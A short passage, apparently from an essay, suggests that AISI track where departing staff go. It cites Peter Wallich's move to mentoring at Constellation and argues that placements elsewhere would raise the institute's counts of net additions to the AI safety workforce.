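AISI could also publish where people go when they leave. GovInsider reports that Peter Wallich now mentors AI safety researchers at Constellation. He still works in the field but no longer counts towards AISI's headcount. If AISI had brought ten people into AI safety who now work for other employers, in posts that would otherwise have stayed empty, each of the three net additions would be ten higher.
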